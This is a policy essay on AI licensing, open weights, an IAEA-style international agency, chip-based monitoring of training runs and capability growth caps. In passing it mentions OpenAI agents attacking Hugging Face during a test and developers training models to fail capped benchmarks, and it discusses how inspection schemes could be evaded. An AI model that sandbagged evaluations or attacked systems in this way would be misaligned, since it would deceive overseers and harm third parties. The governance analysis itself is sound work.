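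There are options between banning the release of a model's weights and allowing it immediately. For example, the developer could offer the model through an API for some months, let vetted researchers study the weights, and publish them if nothing alarming happened. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, when it released the weights of four successively larger versions between February and November. Neither the testimony nor the post included such a procedure.

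### Howard's objection and the reply

Jeremy Howard, an Australian researcher who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that rules of this kind would make society less safe. He was responding mainly to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that Anderljung and colleagues published that July, but his argument applies equally to Altman's licences.

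He began from the claim that nobody can guarantee that users of a general-purpose model will do no harm with it, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore let people use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, and not the model itself. Open-source frontier models cannot meet that standard, because anyone could fine-tune them for a new purpose, even if they were trained in exactly the same way and on the same data as an approved closed model.

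Howard argued that full access would remain with employees of the licensed companies, anyone who could steal the weights, and any organisation able to spend about $100 million on training its own model. If AI became as powerful as its developers predicted, these groups would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that were supposed to regulate them. Other people would compete, bribe and steal to join them. He thought society would be safer if experts everywhere in cybersecurity and biological weapons could use the best models to find and counter threats.

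He wanted governments to regulate how people use models instead of how developers make them. Companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some connections would need safety checks in advance. If DNA printers could help someone make a pathogen, he thought governments should secure the printers, which he considered a smaller job than controlling the world's computers.

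Howard was right that a licence demanding reliable safeguards is incompatible with open weights, and supporters of limits largely accept this. He quoted a passage in which Anderljung and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion to his, that it might be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous frontier capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible".

The argument for such limits is that openness helps attackers more than defenders as models improve. An attacker can remove a model's safeguards quickly, while defenders need much longer to find its dangers and prepare for them. Even when defenders have a fix, it does not reach the copies that people have already downloaded or built into other products. Openness works well for ordinary software because outside programmers can repair the flaws they find, but they cannot repair a model's ability to help design a pathogen in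 the same way, and the world has no quick defense against a new disease. People who hold this view usually want to restrict only the most capable models and give outside researchers other ways to study them.

Recent evidence from cybersecurity, the field from which Howard took his main example, favours the supporters of limits. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, according to a report listed for October 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix has always revealed the flaw, but attackers used to need skill and time to exploit it. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3 and may find more flaws with its help, but they still have to get each fix to millions of users before attackers can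 exploit the flaw.

Howard's claim that developing a model cannot itself be harmful has also become harder to defend. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, not as part of a product on sale. Howard could answer that testing a model is a way of using it, but a law that regulated only applications in medicine, hiring or infrastructure would still not have covered the incident.

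His warning about concentrated power has held up better. A licensing agency that refused to allow open weights would leave the most capable models with a few companies, and OpenAI said little in its proposals about who would monitor those companies' own use of them. Restricting the release of weights is easiest to justify for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where one misuse could kill a great many people and outsiders gain little from the ability. It is hard to justify for general ability, which people mostly use for ordinary work.

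### How soon open models would reach the line

Open models are not far behind closed ones, so the exemption for open-source projects would have been of limited value. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It bases this estimate on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The average gap on the index was 8 points.

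If Congress set a fixed capability threshold, open-weight developers would reach it about four months after the leading companies. Their best models would then need licences, and within a few years the exemption would cover only models that most people had stopped using. A threshold just above the original GPT-4, which Epoch scores at 126, would have applied to OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. That model, released in August 2025, scores 141, although OpenAI trained it with less than a quarter of the compute that Epoch attributes to GPT-4.

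Congress could instead raise the threshold as the leading models improve. The table compares a fixed threshold with a moving one for three open-weight models, two of them from the Chinese company Moonshot. The moving threshold is 5 points below the score of a leading closed model of the time, a gap chosen only for illustration.

| Open-weight model | Score | Leading closed model at the time | Fixed line just above 126 | Moving line |
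|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 140.8 | Grok 4, 147.4 | Licence needed | Exempt below 142.4 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | Licence needed | Exempt below 149.2 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | Licence needed | Exempt below 152.7 |

All three models fall below the moving line and would have been exempt, but each by less than two points. If the line were 7 points below the leader, all three would have needed licences. The scores are not precise enough for such small differences to be reliable. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the model could fall on either side of the line. A real law would also have to measure particular dangers, which a general score does not.

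A licensing threshold that rises with the leading model protects open-source developers by exempting each level of ability after a delay. OpenAI took about eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gain of 8 points. At that pace, a threshold 5 points below the leader would let anyone publish a model's weights without a license about five months after a closed model first reached the same ability. Such a rule makes sense if society can use the delay to prepare, but it makes little sense if the danger is just as great after the delay.

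In his written answers of June, Altman described a threshold that would rise only after existing models had proved safe, which suggests a compromise. But a closed model's safety record would often be poor evidence that open-weight models are safe. The closed model may have caused no harm because its developer blocked dangerous requests and banned the people who made them, so its record does not show that an equally capable model would be safe without those protections.

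The four-month figure is uncertain. Epoch put the lag at around three months in October 2025. It also estimates that open models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more to a regulator than a general average. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. It concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but also that testing open models through outside hosting companies may understate their performance and so exaggerate the gap. If the true lag is eight months instead of four, open-weight developers would still reach a fixed threshold within a year of the leading developers.

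OpenAI has since supported open weights more publicly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported that in 2026 OpenAI joined Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred other organisations in signing an open letter in favour of them. Anthropic, the most notable company not to sign, said that it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Anthropic's position is closer than the letter's to the exemption OpenAI wrote in 2023. The article added that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's condition may soon exclude the best of them.

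### Whether GPT-4 needed a licence

Altman gave the senators two answers on whether OpenAI's own products should need a license. He said yes when Graham asked him whether "these tools you're creating" should be licensed. Later he told Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI, which he said might take a long time.

Altman's answer to Hirono is a better guide than his answer to Graham, who cut him off just after the words "We think any". Altman may well have been about to add the capability condition that he later gave Kennedy. The post supports this reading, because in it OpenAI compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies and thought society would probably handle them appropriately. The main evidence against it is that Altman improvised a persuasion threshold for Ossoff that, applied literally,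 GPT-4 would have crossed.

On the most likely reading, OpenAI could have kept selling everything it offered in May 2023 without a licence, and any rival that only matched GPT-4 would not have needed one either. Altman told Hawley that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so a licensing law passed that summer might have had no immediate effect on OpenAI.

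The licensing proposal would also have left out most of what the senators had complained about. Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was worried about songs in the style of Garth Brooks. Neither problem depends on how close a model is to AGI. Altman wrote in June that many existing laws already applied to OpenAI's products. But a senator who heard him say yes to Graham could easily have thought he was offering to make ChatGPT subject to licensing.

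### High-risk systems in Europe

The European Union was already writing rules for products on the market. Its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers would have to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In 2022, lawmakers considered whether general-purpose models should also count as high-risk, because customers could use them for such decisions.

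OpenAI argued that the EU should not treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. It made this case in a seven-page white paper that it sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022 and that TIME later obtained. Perrigo's TIME report, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), contrasted this lobbying with Altman's repeated calls for global regulation on his tour of world capitals that spring. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it conceded that customers could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways (eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Microsoft and Google had lobbied for a similar result, wanting the strictest duties to fall on companies that deliberately applied AI to a high-risk purpose, not on those that built the general model.

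The version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 gave the makers of foundation models a shorter list of duties instead of treating general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* concluded that the lobbying had succeeded. The result matched what OpenAI had asked for, but larger companies had asked for it too, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI made.

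On 24 May 2023, two days after the superintelligence post, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He was concerned that the draft might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. European politicians objected to what they took as a threat, and on 26 May he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to continue operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

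OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its views. In the statement, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* reprinted, the company said it had given them an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the then-current draft based on its experience. It added that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The white paper was written before ChatGPT existed, and companies routinely comment on draft laws, but when OpenAI sent the paper, it had already finished training GPT-4 and knew that a much more capable model was coming.

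OpenAI's European position is consistent with its American one. In both places it held that existing models needed no special regime, and in Washington it added that future ones would. But it favoured different kinds of rules. In Brussels it argued for regulating uses, which is what Montgomery recommended to the Senate while Altman was proposing to license models. The European duties for high-risk systems were also lighter than a licence, since most providers would have assessed their own compliance. OpenAI resisted these duties, which could have applied to its current products within a few years, but volunteered for heavier ones on products it had not yet built. A company that sincerely believed only future systems were dangerous would do this, and so would one that wanted to look responsible without giving up much immediately, so we cannot tell from the lobbying record which OpenAI was.

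European legislators set a lower threshold for regulation than Altman would have. The final AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". It excuses the makers of open-source models from some paperwork, but only if their models pose no systemic risk. That exemption works like the one OpenAI proposed in 2023, except that a model like GPT-4 is regulated.

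## An international agency modelled on the IAEA

An American licence would bind only developers within reach of American law. At the May hearing, Durbin said Congress might create a great agency, but it would have no control over what came from abroad. He asked the witnesses how an international authority could regulate everyone fairly. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Marcus left the diplomacy to others but expected AI companies to welcome common rules, because models are expensive to train and no company would want to train a separate one for each of 190 countries.

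Altman wanted the United States to lead and "do things first", but thought rules had to be global to be effective. He knew that calling for a global body sounded naive, but gave two reasons for thinking it could work. First, countries had already created the IAEA. Second, frontier models need advanced chips, competitive chips are scarce, and the United States has power over the companies in the supply chain, so he thought it could set standards that other countries would have to work with.

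Chips did give the United States leverage in 2023. Nvidia, an American company, designed most of the chips used to train frontier models, a Taiwanese company manufactured them, and a Dutch company was the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The US government had restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022. But a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and the leverage shrinks as it succeeds. The United States could also use chips to persuade China to accept inspections only if it was willing to sell China chips afterwards.

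Graham doubted that a world organisation would achieve much without China. Altman replied that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization" as long as some set of controls had global effect. This fits Altman's point about chips, because a government that decides who can buy them can attach conditions without a treaty. Controlling sales might keep China behind, but it would not make Chinese research safer, which was closer to what Graham was asking about. Welch said he would trust an American agency more than international discussions, and Altman thought the United States could have both. In his written answers in June, Altman supported efforts to harmonise AI rules, such as those of the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials that had no inspectors.

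### Coordination, an inspectorate and safety research

OpenAI's first proposal of 22 May was that the leading developers coordinate to keep superintelligence safe and give society time to adjust. They could work in a joint government project or under a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability, backed by a new organisation. The post's third proposal was research on making a superintelligence safe. OpenAI started a team for this in July 2023 and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

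The second proposal was the international authority. For any effort above the threshold, it would be able to:

- inspect systems
- require audits
- test whether developers comply with safety standards
- restrict how widely developers deploy a system
- restrict levels of security, which presumably means setting minimum protections against theft

OpenAI ended the list with "etc.", so it may have had other powers in mind. It did not say that developers would need the authority's permission before training or releasing a model. But an authority with these powers could stop a release by setting conditions that the developer could not meet, which would have nearly the same effect as refusing a licence.

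Under OpenAI's plan, companies and then individual countries would adopt some of the requirements before the agency existed. Governments built the nuclear system in the opposite order, creating the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before a treaty obliged most countries to accept its inspections. OpenAI's order would let an agency start with methods that companies and national regulators had already tried. But the first country to act would slow its own developers while it waited for the others, which was the first danger Altman had named to Welch.

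OpenAI also wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Individual countries would decide other matters, such as what an AI system may say. This would make agreement easier, because the agency would not have to settle disputes over political content. Coons had told the witnesses, for example, that China insisted on AI that reinforced the Communist Party's values. The limit is harder to apply to persuasion, which Altman had proposed as a reason to require a licence for a model. A government might call a model's ability to change millions of people's minds a threat to civilisation, or it might call this a domestic matter and refuse inspections.

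Later in the post, OpenAI argued against trying to stop superintelligence because that would need "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. This is also a reason to doubt OpenAI's own plan. An agency that only slowed development would need much of the same surveillance, because a secret project can break a limit on the pace of development as easily as a ban. Slowing development is still easier to negotiate, since nobody has to give up the technology, and a cheat may gain less over rivals who are developing it slowly than over rivals who have stopped.

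### How the IAEA inspects

The IAEA grew out of a December 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Its statute took effect in July 1957 and tasked it with promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checking that countries did not use its assistance for military purposes. It still does both, and *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* lists nuclear power and nuclear techniques for development as major programmes alongside verification.

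Most IAEA inspections are based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968. The treaty let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, but committed them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept the IAEA's safeguards, a system of declarations, accounting and inspections. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

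Under a safeguards agreement, a country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and gives the agency the designs of its facilities. Inspectors then check each facility's books:

missing material = opening stock + material received − material sent out − closing stock

The difference between a plant's recorded and measured nuclear material should be zero, but no measurement is perfect. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, so material for ten bombs could go undetected if inspectors relied on the records alone. They therefore also use cameras, tamper-proof seals and laboratory samples. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with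 the IAEA*, inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity in time for other countries to respond, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

Careful accounting does not reveal material that a country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, an optional second agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor notes that the IAEA can credibly rule out both diversion and secret activity only in countries with both agreements in force.

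If the IAEA's 35-member board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported North Korea in 1993. Inspectors had analysed samples of the country's plutonium the year before and concluded that it had produced more than it had declared, and it had refused them access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea left the agency in 1994, expelled the remaining inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Quartz's report on OpenAI's post cited North Korea as a reason to doubt that a similar agency could control AI. The inspectors detected the deception 14 years before the test, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked.

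Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose sight of a programme. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That November, the agency's director general told the board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but needed more cooperation to restore full inspections (IAEA, 2025). American diplomats asked the board for a clearer mandate on verification and reporting (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). In a June 2026 resolution, the board was still trying to settle "long outstanding safeguards issues" (IAEA, 2026). A gap that long would do more damage in AI, where the leading companies replace their best models every few months.

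The agency does all this with only about 300 inspectors. By its own count, it applied safeguards in 190 countries in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Nuclear Engineering International reported that its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, which averages about 47 days each. By June 2025, 191 countries had safeguards agreements in force, but the IAEA said it could no longer reach a conclusion about some countries that had little nuclear material and had never updated an old, simplified version of the agreement.

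The IAEA is also short of money. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid contributions to the regular budget at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025, implying total contributions due of around €400 million. An AI inspectorate could probably operate on a similar budget, because it would have far fewer sites to visit, but it would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspected.

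### A stronger authority than the IAEA

National regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not the IAEA, decide whether a company may build or run a nuclear reactor. The IAEA publishes safety standards, but these bind a country's own nuclear programme only if the country agrees to them, and the agency's safety experts visit by invitation. Its inspectors check what happens to nuclear material but cannot close a plant for being unsafe. The authority OpenAI proposed would have tested AI systems against safety standards and restricted their use, combining the IAEA's job with much of a national regulator's.

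The closer precedent is the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect and license the rest. His plan resembles a body that combines OpenAI's joint government project with its inspectorate. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The IAEA, created eleven years later, was what countries were willing to accept instead.

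An AI agency with only the IAEA's actual powers would be weaker than the one OpenAI proposed, but it could still be useful. Its inspectors would check what developers declared and report violations, while national governments decided which models to allow. Such an agency would be easier to negotiate, but it would depend on each government having a licensing system, or at least a ban it was willing to enforce.

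### Chips in place of uranium

Nuclear inspections work because every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. OpenAI hoped that tracking compute and energy could do something similar for superintelligence. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, and the rest of the system would have to follow from them:

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
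|---|---|---|---|
| Control a scarce input | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | The same chips have many ordinary uses |
| Declare | Stocks and plant designs | Chips, data centres and planned training runs | Developers need fewer chips each year for the same capability |
| Keep accounts | Kilograms in and out | Chip locations and records of use | Someone can copy a model without removing anything |
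| Inspect | Seals, cameras and samples | Chip logs, security checks and model tests | Inspectors would see trade secrets and customers' data |
| Find secret sites | Environmental samples and satellite images | Electricity use, heat and chip sales | A modest training site looks like any other data centre |
| Respond | Report to the Security Council | No agreed body | The United States and China can both veto |

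Two months before OpenAI's post, Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a way to monitor large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the weights they were training, and developers would keep a record of each large training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check whether the snapshots came from the declared runs, repeating small parts of the training where necessary. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly assemble a large stock.

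Sampling is effective because a frontier training run needs so many chips. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 180 days then takes about 16,000 chips. In a country with a million declared chips, that is 1.6 per cent. If every chip used in the run would reveal it, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one is

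1 − (1 − 0.016)ⁿ

Sampling 200 chips gives a 96 per cent chance of catching the run. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with 10²⁵ operations, the run would need only 1,600 chips, and the same sample would have a 27 per cent chance of catching it. Inspectors would need to sample about 1,900 chips to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Falling compute needs would therefore make declared data centres harder to inspect, but inspection would still be practical.

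Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were as fast as H100s, they could support eight training runs of the size in the example. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects made in a few factories, but governments did not start counting early enough. An inspectorate would begin with millions of chips already in use and no complete record of where they are.

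Electricity use is a useful clue only for the largest sites. Including their servers and cooling, 16,000 H100s draw about 24 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. A site that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. Tracking energy use would therefore help find the projects most likely to lead to superintelligence if, as OpenAI assumed, those projects remain enormous.

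The comparison with nuclear material is weakest after training. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, whereas a model's weights can be copied without anything going missing. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a portable drive. Distillation transfers some of a model's ability to another model without copying the weights. An AI inspectorate could count chips to see who was building a frontier model, but it would have to rely on security inside the developer's data centre to control where the model went. OpenAI included security levels among the agency's powers, which suggests it recognised this problem.

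More recent research has looked for ways to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods for overseeing work that uses thousands of high-end chips. One relies on security features built into the chips and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. But some of the devices have not yet been built or seriously tested, so a government signing an agreement now could not rely on them.

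The less compute a dangerous system needs, the stricter inspections must be. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A university department can own a cluster of that size, so inspectors would visit thousands of owners, whereas the agency OpenAI described might visit a few dozen data centres. OpenAI's version is much more practical, but only while dangerous systems need large data centres.

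### Which countries would accept inspections

The IAEA spends most of its effort on countries without nuclear weapons. The five countries that the NPT allows to keep them have accepted safeguards on some civilian facilities, but not on their weapons programmes. An AI agency would instead have to start with the United States and China, which produce the most capable models and are best able to refuse inspectors. Both also have military uses for AI and could veto any punishment in the Security Council.

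The leading AI powers also could not be offered the same bargain as NPT members without nuclear weapons, which gained civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. The AI powers already have the technology, but they could gain assurance about each other. That would matter to a government that fears a rival's superintelligence more than it values its own lead. Altman's chip leverage could give other countries an incentive, because the United States could sell chips to those that accepted inspections.

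*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate the companies within its borders. Governments would agree not to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can restrict flights by airlines from countries with poor supervision.

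Certification deals well with private developers. They are less of a difference from nuclear power than they first appear, because private companies also own many nuclear plants, and the IAEA reaches them through their governments. But the plan leaves out military AI, and a ban on imports would be hard to apply when almost every product involves some AI. The ban would put real pressure on a small country that sheltered a reckless developer, but much less on China or the United States, since many countries could not afford to stop trading with either.

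In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues questioned whether one body should do everything. They separated four jobs: building scientific agreement about the risks, setting standards and possibly monitoring compliance, spreading access to the technology, and conducting safety research. Several of these models had come up at the Senate hearing. Coons suggested the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises research for governments, and Marcus suggested CERN, the European physics laboratory, neither of which carries out inspections. Separate bodies could start sooner, because countries can agree to pool research long before they trust one another with inspections. One co-author, Miles Brundage, then worked at OpenAI, which had thanked him for help with its post.

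### A yearly limit on capability

OpenAI's growth limit would have needed a number, but OpenAI did not propose one. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, has risen by about 15 points a year since spring 2024. A cap at half that rate would allow 7.5 points a year, so a year's progress would take two years. Under that cap, OpenAI's step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would have taken nearly 13 months instead of about eight and a half.

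In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. A cap at half the recent pace would therefore have held progress slightly below its rate in the years before April 2024, when many people already thought AI was moving too fast for governments. The cap would have given governments more time, but it would not have felt like a pause.

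But an index is a poor basis for a law. Epoch fixed the scale by setting one older model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and old models' scores can change when it adds benchmarks or corrects results. Its uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is about 11 points wide, which is more than the cap would allow in a year. A developer and a regulator could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the developer was within the limit or a year ahead of it.

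The cap would also give developers, who now want high benchmark scores, a reason to seek low ones. They could keep a model capable and still get a low score by training it to fail the tests that count toward the cap. A general score could also stay the same while a model learned to design a pathogen. And a developer learns the score only after paying for the training, so it would sometimes have to shelve a finished model.

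In February 2023 OpenAI suggested limiting the growth of compute, which avoids several of these problems because developers can calculate compute in advance. But the limit would slow progress less than it seems. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. Limiting training runs to a doubling each year would still leave sixfold growth. Progress that would otherwise take two years would take about two years and nine months, compared with four years under a cap that halved the overall rate of progress. Scarcer compute might also slow research into algorithms, which would lengthen the delay.

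Developers would also need a government or a treaty to authorise the limit, because competitors that privately agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. What OpenAI called the "backing power" of a new organisation could have been used to authorise the limit as well as to catch developers that broke it.

The idea returned in September 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". A company can admit evaluators on its own, but limiting the pace requires other companies to join. Three days after the essay appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

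### International oversight since 2023

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. His advisory body on AI considered the idea, but its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, did not recommend an agency for the time being. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. Both are closer to the climate panel Coons had suggested as a model than to an inspection agency.

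OpenAI's emphasis changed with the politics in Washington. In March 2025 it sent the White House proposals for an AI strategy that would spread American AI among democratic countries and keep it from China. At the Senate hearing that May, Fortune reported, Altman stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow American AI. These positions do not rule out an international agency, but an agency without China would not cover the country Graham was worried about.

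OpenAI returned to shared oversight in November 2025 with *AI progress and recommendations*. It expected ordinary regulation to help little if superintelligence arrived very quickly. Developers would then probably have to work closely with governments and safety institutes in several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. The document did not mention an inspectorate. In February 2026, Altman told an AI summit in New Delhi that the world may need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI internationally, able to respond rapidly as circumstances changed. This was more tentative than OpenAI's 2023 statement that such an agency was "likely" to be needed, and coordination is a milder job than inspection.

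In September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council, to which an IAEA-style agency would report violations. The Associated Press described the meeting in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Two days later, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and said the next exchange was due by November.

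The two governments described it slightly differently. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference could matter if the governments ever discuss limits, because a dialogue about superintelligence would concern the few systems OpenAI wanted to inspect, while one about AI could cover anything from trade to chatbots. An incident channel also depends on each government choosing to report what went wrong. The day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). That position is hard to reconcile with a yearly limit on growth.

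## How a frontier-only rule divides costs between leading companies and newcomers

When Welch asked what could go wrong with an AI agency, Altman and Marcus both said it might keep small companies out. Altman worried that a smaller company might not be able to bear the cost of complying, though OpenAI could. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Marcus agreed and added the danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. He warned that Congress might appear to act but achieve nothing except "so much burden that only the big players can do it".

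Congress could address Altman's worry by exempting small companies. Marcus's worry is harder to address, because an agency captured by the leading companies could interpret almost any rule in their favor. Blumenthal took up the point a few minutes later, warning that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger" and shut out responsible competitors.

Booker had already pointed out that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic, and asked Altman whether this concentration worried him. Altman expected many people to build models but only a few companies to build the most advanced ones, and he saw "benefits and danger" in that. The benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to watch, but he said there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice. Marcus was frightened that a handful of companies could shape people's beliefs using data that outsiders knew nothing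 about. When Booker returned to the subject, Altman asked for "incredible scrutiny" of OpenAI and its competitors, and argued that selling access to its models made the technology widely available. Booker replied that he had heard such promises about earlier technologies and seen them fail.

Altman's two positions are compatible as long as newcomers stay small. They conflict when a newcomer wants to become the next OpenAI, because an agency that prefers to have few licence holders has little reason to help another company qualify.

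### Four groups of companies

The companies already above the frontier threshold would do most of the paperwork, applying for a licence for each new frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expected a few companies to apply only once or twice a year each, and compliance to cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development.

That fraction is easy to calculate. Let F be the fixed compliance cost, meaning the part that does not grow with the size of the company, and T the cost of training the model. The relative burden is F divided by T. The figures here are invented, with F set at $5 million:

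| Training run | Training cost (T) | Burden (F/T) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company, above the line | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| Newcomer, just above the line | $100 million | 5% |
| Newcomer, after the cost of crossing has fallen | $20 million | 25% |
| Newcomer, after it has fallen further | $5 million | 100% |
| Any developer below the line | Any amount | 0% |

Both companies pay the same $5 million to comply, but a newcomer about to cross the threshold carries ten times the leader's burden relative to its spending. If the threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, the newcomer's burden rises until compliance costs as much as training. The leader still spends $1 billion on each new model, so its burden stays at 0.5 per cent of that spending.

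The speed of this change depends on the kind of threshold. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of crossing a compute threshold, but better algorithms do not, because the developer still has to use the same number of operations. Both reduce the cost of crossing a capability threshold. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of crossing a compute threshold would fall from $100 million to $5 million in about nine years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the cost of crossing a capability threshold would fall that far in about two years. Altman preferred a capability threshold, which, if fixed, would start to apply to small companies much sooner.

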